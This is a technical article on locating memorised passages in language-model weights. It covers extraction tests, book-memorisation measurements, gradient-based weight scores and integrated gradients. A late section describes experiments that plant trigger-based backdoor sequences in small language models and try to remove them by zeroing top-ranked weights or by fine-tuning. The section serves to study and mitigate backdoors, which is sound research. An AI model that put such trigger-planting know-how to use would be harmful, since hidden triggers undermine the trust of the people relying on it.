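# Locating memorised text in the weights of language models, and what scoring weights one at a time leaves out

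## Memorised text and the question of where a model keeps it

Most of what a large language model writes appears nowhere in the documents it was trained on. Given the opening of certain training passages, though, a model will continue them word for word, sometimes for pages. Researchers call this memorisation. A model running without internet access can reproduce such a passage only from its weights, the numbers set during training, so the weights must hold the passage in some form. Localisation is the attempt to find which weights are responsible for it.

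### The parts of a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Most of the calculation is multiplying lists of numbers by matrices. Each trained number in those matrices is called a weight, or parameter, and a large model has billions of them.

Most language models are transformers, which stack blocks that each contain an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer carries information between positions in the text. Each of its attention heads computes how much the current position should draw on each earlier one, then brings over a transformed version of the information there. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the position, applies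 a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, multiplies its output vector by the resulting value, and adds that to the layer's output. Each neuron therefore has many incoming weights and many outgoing weights.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a small network that predicts text one character at a time. It has four blocks, each with six attention heads and a feed-forward layer of 1,536 neurons, and it represents each position in the text with 384 numbers. Each neuron has 384 incoming weights and 384 outgoing ones, and each head has about 98,000 weights. Excluding offsets and scaling terms, the four blocks hold roughly 7.1 million weights, grouped into 6,144 neurons and 24 heads.

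Training adjusts a language model's weights to lower a loss. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large when that token was a surprise. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly while every other weight stayed fixed. Gradients are attractive for localisation because one backward pass through the network computes every entry, and minus the weight times its gradient, called the first-order score, estimates the effect of removing a weight without actually removing it.

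### Testing for a memorised passage

The standard test for memorisation splits a training passage in two and checks whether a model prompted with the first part produces the second. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token string in the training data and the model produces it when prompted with that string. They use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. In their example, the training set contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable with four words of context if the model completes it from "My phone number is".

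Researchers commonly use 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation, though *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) uses 32 of each. When the two lengths are equal, a passage is k-extractable if, given its first k tokens, the model's most likely next k tokens match the passage exactly. "Memorised sequence" is a looser term for a training passage whose continuation the model reproduces exactly or nearly when given its opening.

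A passage fails the exact version of the test if a single token changes, so results don't always reproduce. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reran the test on passages from an existing catalogue of 32-extractable text for the Pythia models, a family of open models with public training data. Around 10–20% of the passages failed. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and the group suspects small numerical differences in hardware and code.

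A continuous measure avoids that cliff. Write a passage as tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, with the first $k$ as the prompt and the next $T$ as the continuation, and write $\theta$ for the weights. The memorisation loss is the average negative log-probability of the true continuation:

$$L_{\text{mem}}(\theta; x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\left(x_{k+t}\mid x_1,\dots,x_{k+t-1}\right)$$

At each position the model receives the true earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones, so a single forward pass over the passage gives every term. If the model instead sampled tokens one by one from its full distribution, it would generate the whole continuation with probability $\exp(-T\,L_{\text{mem}})$.

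Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use a probability of this kind as their test, counting a passage as extracted when the model gives its exact 50-token continuation a probability of at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the tokens must average about 87% each (a geometric mean), which corresponds to a memorisation loss of about 0.14. The match with the formula is close but not exact, because their sampling rule keeps only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities.

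Localisation methods mostly differentiate the loss, because exact match is a yes-or-no measure and has no useful gradient. They then tend to judge success by exact match. The two measures can give different results, because a small rise in loss at one token may end the exact match while the rest of the passage remains as likely as before.

A match can also mislead in the other direction, when the continuation is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared passages from a model's training data with similar passages written after its training ended. OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training set, completed 10-token stretches of unseen Wikipedia text about 24% as often as stretches it had trained on. Roughly a quarter of the apparent hits at that length therefore reflect predictability, which is a good reason to distrust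 demonstrations built on short phrases. This matters for localisation too, because weights that seem to store a guessable phrase may just handle ordinary English.

### How much open models memorise

The book study by Cooper and colleagues covers 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used for training. For each book, the group took a window of 100 tokens and used the first 50 as the prompt and the last 50 as the target. They then moved the window forward ten characters and repeated the test until the end of the book. They report coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

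Most models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, though there were extreme exceptions. Coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was about 96% when the required probability was 0.1%, and still 43% when it was 50%. The same model had memorised under 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs suing Meta. Pythia 12B also trained on Books3 but has memorised almost none of *Harry Potter*, so a book's presence in the training data does not by itself determine whether a model memorises it.

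An average extraction rate hides how much a model has memorised of individual books. Llama 3.1 70B's rate is only about 0.6% across random passages from Books3, yet the model has memorised nearly all of one book in that dataset, *1984*.

Coverage measured in windows does not prove that a model can recite a whole book, because every window starts from genuine text. To test this on *Harry Potter*, the group gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of chapter one and let it continue from its own output. They used beam search, a deterministic procedure that tracks several high-probability continuations at once. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, where the script inserted the next chapter heading. The result was a near-exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Chance is an implausible explanation for the main results, because in the group's controls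 on books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold.

Even these figures are undercounts, because they include only exact matches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a continuation as a match if it is within five token insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original. Of the Wikipedia passages tested from OLMo 2 32B's training data, 0.61% are extractable under the strictest test, which requires an exact match with greedy decoding. Allowing five edits raises the figure to 1.62%. Also replacing greedy decoding with the probability threshold raises it to 2.57%, about four times the first figure. The rate for held-out passages stays near zero in all three tests.

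In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) use a passage from *The Great Gatsby* to show how an exact-match test can miss memorised text. Llama 1 13B gives the correct continuation a probability of 14.3%, but it gives 14.8% to a version that ends with an ellipsis where the book has a full stop. Greedy decoding produces the ellipsis, so the exact test records a failure. For Llama 2 70B on the same novel, 1,606 passages pass only when near matches count, and in 1,289 of them the exact text has zero probability under the sampling rule. Typical differences are a space beside a dash or a variant spelling. Testing whether deleting weights has removed a passage therefore requires checking for near matches as well as the exact text.

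### Two meanings of attribution

Researchers use the word "attribution" for two different questions about where an output comes from. The first, training data attribution, is the question of which training examples influenced the output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) describes the gold standard as a counterfactual, in which one removes an example from the training set, trains the model again and sees how the prediction changes. Retraining the model for every example is impractical, so practical methods estimate the change, often from gradients, and produce a ranked list of documents.

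Weight attribution aims to identify which weights in a trained model produce the output, and its result is a set of positions in the model's matrices. Researchers test the result by ablation, which means removing a component, usually by setting it to zero, and measuring what changes. Neither step requires retraining the model.

Localisation means finding the weights that hold a memorised passage. It is easily confused with finding the training examples the passage came from, because both kinds of method differentiate much the same loss and some work does both at once. Eichin and colleagues, for example, split each change in a passage's loss during training by training example and by group of weights. But answering one question can leave the other unanswered. An investigator might know for certain that a recited paragraph came from one web page and have no idea which weights hold it.

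### Why the location matters

The practical reason to locate memorised text is to remove it. A model may recite someone's private details or a copyrighted chapter, and its developer would like to delete that text without changing what else the model can do. If a small set of weights were responsible for the passage and for little else, zeroing or editing them would take far less compute than training a new model on a cleaned dataset.

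Courts have begun to consider whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, contrast two decisions from 2025. A Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while the High Court in England held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper expect the law to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under that test, establishing infringement would not require knowing where the text is stored. Location would matter for the remedy, however. Cooper and colleagues note that a court could order the destruction of an infringing model, and a developer would much rather remove one book from the model than destroy it.

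Researchers also have a scientific reason to locate memorised text. A model uses the same network to recite a paragraph and to write a new one, and a reliable map of the weights involved would help show whether recitation uses a separate mechanism or is an extreme case of ordinary prediction.

### One weight or many

The unit that a method scores determines what counts as a location. Scoring whole layers takes little compute but gives a coarse answer, and removing a layer usually damages much more than one passage. Attention heads and neurons are smaller, but each still contains hundreds or thousands of weights that may serve different purposes. Many methods combine levels. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, first selects feed-forward layers and then takes the five highest-scoring neurons in each, for at most 25 candidates. Single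 weights are the smallest unit available. The small character model above has over a thousand times as many weights as neurons, and a neuron can contain hundreds of weights of which only one matters for a passage.

The choice of unit alone does not explain the conflicting findings, several of which *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reviews. Stoehr and colleagues (2024) found larger gradients for memorised text in the lower layers, and one attention head there that was strongly associated with memorisation. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers. Both results can be true, because a large gradient shows where small changes to the weights would affect recitation of a passage, while switching off a component shows only that recitation depended on something that passed through it.

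All of these methods have the same limitation when they rank components one at a time. A weight's score describes what would happen if only that weight changed, but recitation depends on a great many weights acting together at every token of the continuation. According to work by Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) that *Guess or Recall?* also describes, certain prompt tokens act as triggers whose representations in the lower layers encode influential tokens of the continuation, and the model fills in the rest using its general command of language. On this account, a recited paragraph is not stored in any single place. If two weights can each sustain the same token without the other, both may score close to zero, even though removing both would lose the token.

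## How a gradient becomes a score for each weight

Ablating every weight in a large model one at a time would take billions of runs. The first-order score replaces those runs with a single gradient, but its approximation is least accurate on text the model predicts well.

### Deriving the score

Take one passage and write $L(\theta)$ for its memorisation loss, $w_i$ for the $i$-th weight and $g_i = \partial L/\partial w_i$ for that weight's entry in the gradient. Suppose weight $i$ changes by an amount $\delta$ while every other weight stays fixed. A Taylor expansion, which rebuilds a function from its derivatives at one point, gives the new loss:

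$$L(\theta + \delta e_i) = L(\theta) + \delta g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 H_{ii} + \dots$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. $H_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weight $i$, and it measures how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves. Setting the weight to zero means choosing $\delta = -w_i$:

$$L(\theta - w_i e_i) - L(\theta) = -w_i g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}w_i^2 H_{ii} - \dots$$

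*Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives the first two terms on the right as a measure of a single weight's importance. Dropping the second of them as well leaves the first-order score:

$$s_i = -w_i g_i$$

If a weight's score is positive, setting the weight to zero should raise the loss, so the weight supports the passage. For instance, if $w_i = 0.5$ and $g_i = -0.02$, increasing the weight would lower the loss, and removing it should raise the loss by about 0.01. If the score is negative, the model should assign the passage a higher probability without the weight.

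On a graph of the loss against this one weight, the estimate follows the tangent line from the trained value back to zero. It is exact if the graph is straight. Otherwise the error depends on how much the slope changes along the way.

### The procedure and its cost

Scoring every weight for one passage takes five steps.

1. Run the model over the passage and compute the memorisation loss.
2. Run one backward pass to obtain $g_i$ for every weight.
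3. Multiply each $g_i$ by $-w_i$.
4. Sort the weights by score and take the highest as candidates.
5. Set the candidates to zero and run the model again to see whether it still recites the passage.

True ablation needs one forward pass per weight, plus one for the intact model. The small character model described earlier has about 7.1 million weights, so this would take about two hours at a thousand passes per second. At the same speed, a model with 8 billion weights would take about three months, and real models of that size run far more slowly. A backward pass typically takes about as much compute as two forward passes, however many weights the model has. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, describe the same trade-off for components of every kind and warn that gradient-based methods, which need less compute, may miss the computations that cause an output.

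The gradient also takes memory to store, since it has one entry for each of the model's weights. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) identifies computing and storing gradients as the overhead that first-order methods still have.

### Origins in pruning

The score comes from pruning, the practice of shrinking a network by deleting the parts that matter least. Pruning deletes the lowest-scoring weights, with the aim of leaving the network's behaviour unchanged. The same score can be used to locate a memorised passage by deleting the highest-scoring weights, in the hope of removing the passage without affecting anything else.

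In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky worked out the idea for whole units in the late 1980s. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a complete pass through the training set for each unit, so they approximated it using a multiplier $\alpha$ on the unit's output, which is 1 when the unit operates normally and 0 when it is removed. Relevance is then the error at $\alpha = 0$ minus the error at $\alpha = 1$, which they approximated by $-\partial E/\partial\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$. The multiplier is only notation and stays at 1 in the network itself.

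In one test, only the first of four inputs was necessary for the right answer. Its relevance was 5.36 when measured by removing it and 0.46 when estimated, while the other three inputs scored near zero on both measures. The estimate was much lower than the measured value but still ranked the right input first, and pruning often requires only the ranking.

Mozer and Smolensky also remarked that the method would work on single connections, with one multiplier for each. If $c_i$ multiplies weight $w_i$, the chain rule gives $\partial L/\partial c_i = w_i g_i$ at $c_i = 1$. Adding their minus sign gives $-w_i g_i$, the first-order score.

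In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) used a Taylor expansion to score feature maps in modern image networks. A feature map is the grid of values that one filter computes from an image. For a feature map with output $h$ and a loss $C$, their "Taylor criterion" is the absolute value of $h\,\partial C/\partial h$, averaged over the grid. They wrote out the remainder of the expansion but neglected it, mostly because calculating it takes a lot of computation. They also assumed that parameters act independently, while acknowledging that they do not. To compensate, they removed one feature map at a time, trained the network a little more and recomputed the scores. A localisation study that scores a passage once and then deletes thousands of weights lacks this safeguard.

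In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) scored individual weights before training. They attached an on/off gate to each weight and took the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate. The score was the absolute value of this derivative divided by the total over all weights. They kept the highest-scoring connections and trained only those. Dividing by the total leaves the ranking unchanged, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes the score without this division, as the absolute value of weight times gradient.

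Lee and colleagues stress that the derivative for a gate measures the effect of shrinking a weight by a small percentage, whereas the ordinary gradient measures the effect of adding a small fixed amount. They also note that very large weights can push a network's nonlinear functions into flat regions and leave the gradients uninformative. They choose the starting weights to avoid this, but someone studying a finished language model can't.

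*A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) calls the first-order expansion the most widely used way to estimate how much removing part of a network changes the loss.

### Variants of the score

The simplest variation is to take the absolute value $|w_i g_i|$, which ignores whether removing the weight would raise or lower the loss. Molchanov and colleagues found in 2016 that pruning by absolute change gave better accuracy than pruning by signed change. They suggest this is because, near the end of training, a component's signed scores average to roughly zero over the data, but their absolute values do not. If the signed scores are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their absolute values average $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which still reflects how strongly the loss responds to the component.

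The argument for absolute scores is weaker when the goal is to delete a passage. A weight with a high absolute score may be suppressing recitation, in which case removing it would make the passage more likely. Signed scores are therefore better for deletion, although absolute scores are more useful for finding every weight involved.

Absolute values also stop contributions from cancelling, which is why *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) averages absolute attributions across facts. This works only if the absolute value comes before the averaging. A weight might raise the probability of one token in a passage and lower that of another by a similar amount. Averaging over tokens first would give it a score near zero, and it would disappear from the ranking.

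Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, use the square, $(w_i g_i)^2$. For single weights on a single passage, this gives the same ranking as the absolute value. When weights are combined into a score for a neuron or filter, the order of adding and squaring matters. If $w_i g_i$ is 0.3 for one weight and −0.3 for another, adding and then squaring gives zero, but squaring and then adding gives 0.18. Molchanov and colleagues found that the square of the sum correlates very poorly with true importance for large groups of weights, again because gradients average towards zero as training converges.

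We can also leave out the weight's value and rank by $|g_i|$ alone. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) do this for GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, scoring each attention or feed-forward matrix by its largest absolute gradient. The gradient measures only the effect of small changes to a weight. This makes it a sensible way to choose weights for further training, which proceeds in small steps, but it can mislead about ablation. Removing a weight that is already almost zero will do almost nothing, even if its gradient is large.

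Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary replacement. If the new value is $r_i$, the first-order score becomes $(r_i - w_i)g_i$. Mozer and Smolensky observed that a constant could replace a unit whose output hardly varies. Setting such a unit to zero removes that constant too and may do damage unrelated to the passage, so researchers sometimes substitute the unit's average output.

A weight's value from earlier in training is a natural substitute for zero. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) restored one layer of an image classifier at a time to its weights from earlier in training, then measured accuracy on examples with deliberately wrong labels. Arora and colleagues interpolate each weight between two saved versions of a model. This kind of score reflects what changed between the two versions. The step between them is often shorter than the step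 to zero, which helps make the approximation accurate.

A high score may also belong to a weight that the model needs for all kinds of text. One correction is to score ordinary text as well and subtract a multiple of the result:

$$s_i(\text{passage}) - \lambda\, s_i(\text{ordinary text})$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily ordinary text counts. Its value matters because Stoehr and colleagues found larger gradients for non-memorised paragraphs than for memorised ones, so a plain subtraction could leave a ranking that mostly reflects the ordinary text. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes an unlearning method with a related score that combines the gradients of two losses, one on text to forget and one on text to retain.

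Stoehr and colleagues use a single objective that rewards a higher loss on the memorised paragraph and penalises any departure from the original model's predictions on a control set of non-memorised paragraphs. At the original weights, the penalty is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. The penalty therefore has no effect on scores computed at those weights, and protects ordinary text only once further training has changed them. This may be one reason their scores look much the same with and without the control set.

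### A worked example

Suppose a model has to choose between the right next token and one alternative. Let $z$ be its margin in favour of the right token, so that the right token's probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$. Let the margin be the sum of two weights, $z = w_1 + w_2$, with $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$. The margin is then 4, the right token's probability is 98.2%, and the loss is 0.018.

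Both weights have the same gradient, $-1/(1+e^4)$, or about −0.018. The score for $w_1$ is therefore 0.054 and the score for $w_2$ is 0.018. Setting $w_1$ to zero reduces the margin to 1 and the probability to 73%, and raises the loss by 0.295. Setting only $w_2$ to zero reduces the margin to 3 and raises the loss by 0.030. The score underestimates the increase in loss by a factor of about 5.5 for $w_1$ and 1.7 for $w_2$.

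The order is still right, but only because the two weights share a gradient. Suppose a third weight of 0.3 affects a different token, where the model's margin is just 1. Its gradient is −0.269, so it scores 0.081, more than $w_1$. But removing it raises the loss by 0.090, less than a third of the increase from removing $w_1$, so the first-order score ranks the less important weight higher.

Mozer and Smolensky ran into this problem in a network with two hidden units. One unit handled a general rule that covered 15 of the 16 inputs, and the other the single exception. When they scored the units with the usual squared error, the exception unit scored slightly higher, at 0.033 against 0.029. The network always learned the exception last, so its error there was still comparatively large, and that one case dominated the score. They switched to the absolute error, whose slope does not shrink as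 the output approaches its target, and the scores became 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

In modern work, Arora and colleagues do something similar by computing their gradient baselines on the difference between the model's raw scores for two competing tokens, before the model converts those scores into probabilities. In the example, this difference is $z$, and scoring it would give exact answers because $z$ is a straight-line function of each weight. In a real network, the difference isn't a straight-line function of each weight, but it doesn't level off just because the model has become confident.

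### Why memorised text has flat gradients

The example reflects a general property of the loss. If the model gives the true token a probability of $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is $-(1-p)$, and the gradients for all the other tokens' raw scores add up to $1-p$. Every weight affects the loss through those raw scores, so when $p$ is 0.999, each weight's gradient for that token carries a factor of about a thousandth. The weight does not shrink along with its gradient, so removing it is still as large a step as before.

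The estimate therefore gets worse as the model learns a passage more thoroughly. Doubling both weights in the example, to 6 and 2, reduces the first weight's score from 0.054 to 0.002. Removing that weight still adds 0.127 to the loss, so the score now underestimates the effect by a factor of about 63, up from 5.5.

Gradients are large while a network is memorising an example and small once it has finished. Stoehr and colleagues measured gradients in a finished model and found that they were smaller for memorised paragraphs than for others. Maini and colleagues found that mislabelled images, which a classifier can only memorise, had gradients about ten times larger than correctly labelled ones, but they measured these during training, while the classifier was still learning the wrong labels.

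Pruning researchers have long known about near-zero gradients, and some older methods drop the first-order term and rely on second derivatives. *MoreauPruner* (2024) explains that the term came back for language models because pruners usually compute scores on text from outside the training data, where the gradient is not close to zero. A memorised passage is training data by definition, so localisation methods cannot avoid the problem this way.

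This is also a reason for caution about the best evidence for the score. Molchanov and colleagues reported in 2019 that their estimates had a rank correlation of over 93% with a reliable measure of true importance. They scored filters in image classifiers, averaging over many images, and the network was presumably unsure about quite a few of those images. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how well the score works on a single passage for which the model has almost no loss.

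Attention is another source of flat gradients. An attention head turns its raw scores into proportions with the softmax function, which is nearly flat when a proportion is close to 0 or 1. *AtP* (2024) examines this problem in attribution patching, which applies the first-order estimate to a model's internal activations instead of its weights. It reports that the estimate badly understates the effect of many components, especially among the queries and keys that determine where a head attends. Its correction recomputes the attention proportions exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention proportion $a$ becomes large only after its raw score changes by about $\ln(1/a)$, which is nearly 7 for a proportion of 0.001. The slope at the starting point gives little indication of this later increase.

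These errors may be concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that four components account for 80% of the error in GPT-2. If the same were true of weights, it would make sense to ablate a short list of them directly, though the weights that most need checking may be ones the gradient ranks very low.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

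One fix is to include the second-order term. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) argues that this term makes up most of the error in attribution patching, and that one extra calculation with the Hessian is enough to obtain it. In the worked example, including it raises the estimate for removing $w_1$ from 0.054 to only 0.133, less than half of the true 0.295. The estimate stays too low because the whole region around the trained weights is nearly flat, so the curvature there is small.

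Measuring the slope at several points between the trained value and zero works better. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced a systematic way to do this, called integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They designed it to attribute a network's output to parts of its input, such as pixels, and motivated it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so a score based only on the gradient there is also zero, even though the output would be 0 without the input.

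Their method picks a baseline, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual values and averages the gradient along the way. For a single weight with a baseline of zero, and every other weight held fixed, the score is

$$\text{IG}_i = -w_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w_i \to \alpha w_i} d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0, with the weight absent, to 1, with the weight at its trained value. The first-order score uses only the gradient at $\alpha = 1$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the full integral equals the loss without the weight minus the loss with it, so the score is exactly the effect of ablation. In practice one samples the gradient at a limited number of points. For the two weights in the example, the estimates improve quickly:

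| Gradients used | Rise in loss from zeroing $w_1$ | Rise in loss from zeroing $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the trained value | 0.054 | 0.018 |
| One, halfway to zero | 0.228 | 0.029 |
| Four, evenly spaced | 0.291 | 0.030 |
| Actual effect | 0.295 | 0.030 |

Most of the improvement comes from computing a single gradient at the middle of the step instead of the start. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports something similar for activations, where midpoint gradients give estimates closer to the true effect than gradients at the starting point do.

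Integrated gradients doesn't save time when scoring a single weight. It needs several backward passes to approximate a result that one forward pass with the weight set to zero gives exactly. The method saves time only when all the components move along the path together, because each backward pass then gives a gradient for every component. Sundararajan and colleagues report that it usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) uses 16 steps to look for the neurons behind memorised sequences.

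When all the weights move together, the language model barely functions near the zero end of the path, so its gradients there may have little to do with how the trained model recites memorised text. Researchers often choose a path that disrupts the model less. *Navigating by Old Maps* describes a method that raises a neuron's activation from zero to its original value, and Arora and colleagues use paths between two actual inputs or two saved versions of the weights.

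The choice of path is partly a convention. The original paper presented integrated gradients as the only method of its kind that satisfies certain natural requirements. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that researchers have since found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of conditions that do identify the method uniquely.

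Scores from a joint path also differ from the effects of removing each weight alone. In the worked example, shrinking both weights together gives $w_1$ a score of 0.506 and $w_2$ a score of 0.169, while the true effects of removing them individually are 0.295 and 0.030. The joint scores add up to the effect of removing both weights at once.

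## Ranking weights by gradient to find and suppress memorised passages

Researchers first ranked parts of a network by their role in memorisation while studying image classifiers, where wrong labels make it easy to tell what the network has memorised. Maini and colleagues used such labels in their 2023 experiments, and later work on language models adopted their objective and search.

### Mislabelled images

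Maini and colleagues trained a small vision transformer and two sizes of ResNet, a common convolutional image network. In most experiments they first gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label. Many researchers at the time believed networks memorise such examples in their last few layers, so the group began by testing layers.

Their first test, gradient accounting, measured the size of the gradients that clean and mislabelled images produced in each layer during each pass through the training data. The mislabelled images produced larger gradients throughout the network, and no single layer stood out. The gradients from the two groups also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites, stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of the period when the network was learning the wrong labels.

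Next, they ran the test described earlier, rewinding one layer of the finished network at a time. The network's accuracy on the wrong labels had still been below 20% at the 30th of its 50 passes through the data. Yet they could often rewind a single layer to a point before then, and the network still predicted those labels. Rewinding the last layers had little effect. The layers that did matter varied with the architecture and were mostly the same ones that mattered for clean images.

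A stricter test reset one layer to its random starting values, froze the rest of the network and trained the reset layer on clean images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels it had memorised, even though the reset layer was not retrained on the mislabelled images. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to produce those labels. A failure to recover the labels would be much weaker evidence about where they were stored, because the retrained layer might have settled on a different solution.

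Having found no special layer, the group looked for individual units. For an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, in a training set of $n$ images, their search picks the unit $j$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}\left[\ell(x_i,y_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell(x_k,y_k)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one image. Subtracting the average loss steers the search away from units that the whole dataset needs. The search sets the chosen unit to zero, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the network changes its answer for that image. A unit here is a single weight in a linear layer but a whole channel, the output of one filter, in a convolutional layer. The group also averaged the network's output over five noisy versions of the image, so that the search couldn't succeed just by exploiting the network's sensitivity to tiny changes.

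In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, changing the model's answer for an image took the removal of 5.1 units on average if the image was mislabelled and 15.7 if it was clean. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten removals. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10% higher after the removals for mislabelled images than after those for clean ones. The chosen units came from many layers, in similar proportions for both kinds of image.

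These results are good evidence against a single memorisation layer, but weaker evidence that the network stores each wrong label in five places. One channel can contain hundreds or thousands of weights. A mislabelled cat also still looks like a cat, so what the network has learned about cats in general may favour the correct label, and removing a few channels may be enough to restore it. The low count would then reflect how fragile the memorised answer is as well as how compactly the network stores it.

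The formula as printed also ranks weights by the gradient alone, so it does not estimate the effect of setting a weight to zero. The search partly compensates by recomputing the gradient and checking the answer after every removal, which most later rankings do not do.

Maini and colleagues then tried to control in advance where memorisation would occur. Their "example-tied dropout" keeps some units active for every image and assigns each image a few extra units that are active only when the network trains on it. On CIFAR-10, switching off all the extra units after training cut accuracy on mislabelled images from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on clean training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Most of the clean images that the network then got wrong were mislabelled in the original dataset, ambiguous or unusual, as one would expect if it had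 memorised those too.

The technique did not transfer directly to text. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) tried it on small language models, where it stopped recitation but also stopped the models from learning ordinary text. *Memorization Sinks* had more success with a related scheme that sends repeated text to a reserved set of neurons. This scheme depends on every copy of a passage activating the same neurons, and it isolates memorised text less well when half the copies carry the wrong identifier. Neither scheme helps with a model already trained in the usual way.

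### Zeroing the top-ranked weights in a language model

Sakarvadia and colleagues also applied gradient rankings to finished language models. They trained small four-layer models on Wikipedia text after planting two kinds of artificial sequence in the data. In a "noise" sequence, they altered tokens at random positions. They counted the sequence as memorised if the model, given the clean opening, continued with the altered text. In a "backdoor" sequence, a trigger token was followed by a single token repeated to the end.

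They compared Maini and colleagues' greedy search with two methods of their own. Both add up gradients over all the memorised sequences and set the weights with the largest totals to zero, but one ranks weights within each layer and the other ranks them across the whole model. The table also includes brief fine-tuning (further training) on corrected versions of the planted sequences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on test text, so lower is better.

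| Intervention | Noise sequences recited | Perplexity | Backdoors recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 56.9 | 100% | 63.2 |
| Greedy search | 0% | 70.9 | 95.1% | 105.2 |
| Largest gradients in each layer | 0.2% | 58.8 | 93.5% | 190.0 |
| Largest gradients in the whole model | 0.4% | 71.5 | 100% | 612.5 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected sequences | 0% | 74.8 | 0% | 79.9 |

Zeroing weights ranked within each layer nearly eliminated recitation of the noise sequences and raised perplexity by only about 3%. Ranking all the model's weights together did more damage, perhaps because gradients differ in scale between layers and a single ranking can select too many weights from one layer.

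The same methods wrecked the model before they removed the backdoors. This may partly be because the model had learned every backdoor but only 13% of the noise sequences, so the loss on the backdoors was already almost flat when Sakarvadia and colleagues ranked the weights. A backdoor is also closer to a rule than to a passage, since the same trigger works in many contexts, and the model may implement it in more than one way. A ranking that works on weakly memorised text can fail on text the model has learned thoroughly, which is the kind people most want to remove.

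Fine-tuning removed the backdoors completely, in about six seconds, without using a ranking at all.

### Retraining only the weights with large gradients

Stoehr and colleagues used gradients to choose which weights to retrain. They worked with GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and 100-token paragraphs from the Pile, the model's public training dataset. Given the first 50 tokens of a paragraph, the model reproduced the remaining 50 exactly for 442 paragraphs. The comparison set contained 12,422 paragraphs on which the model's continuation matched at most ten tokens before diverging from the true text.

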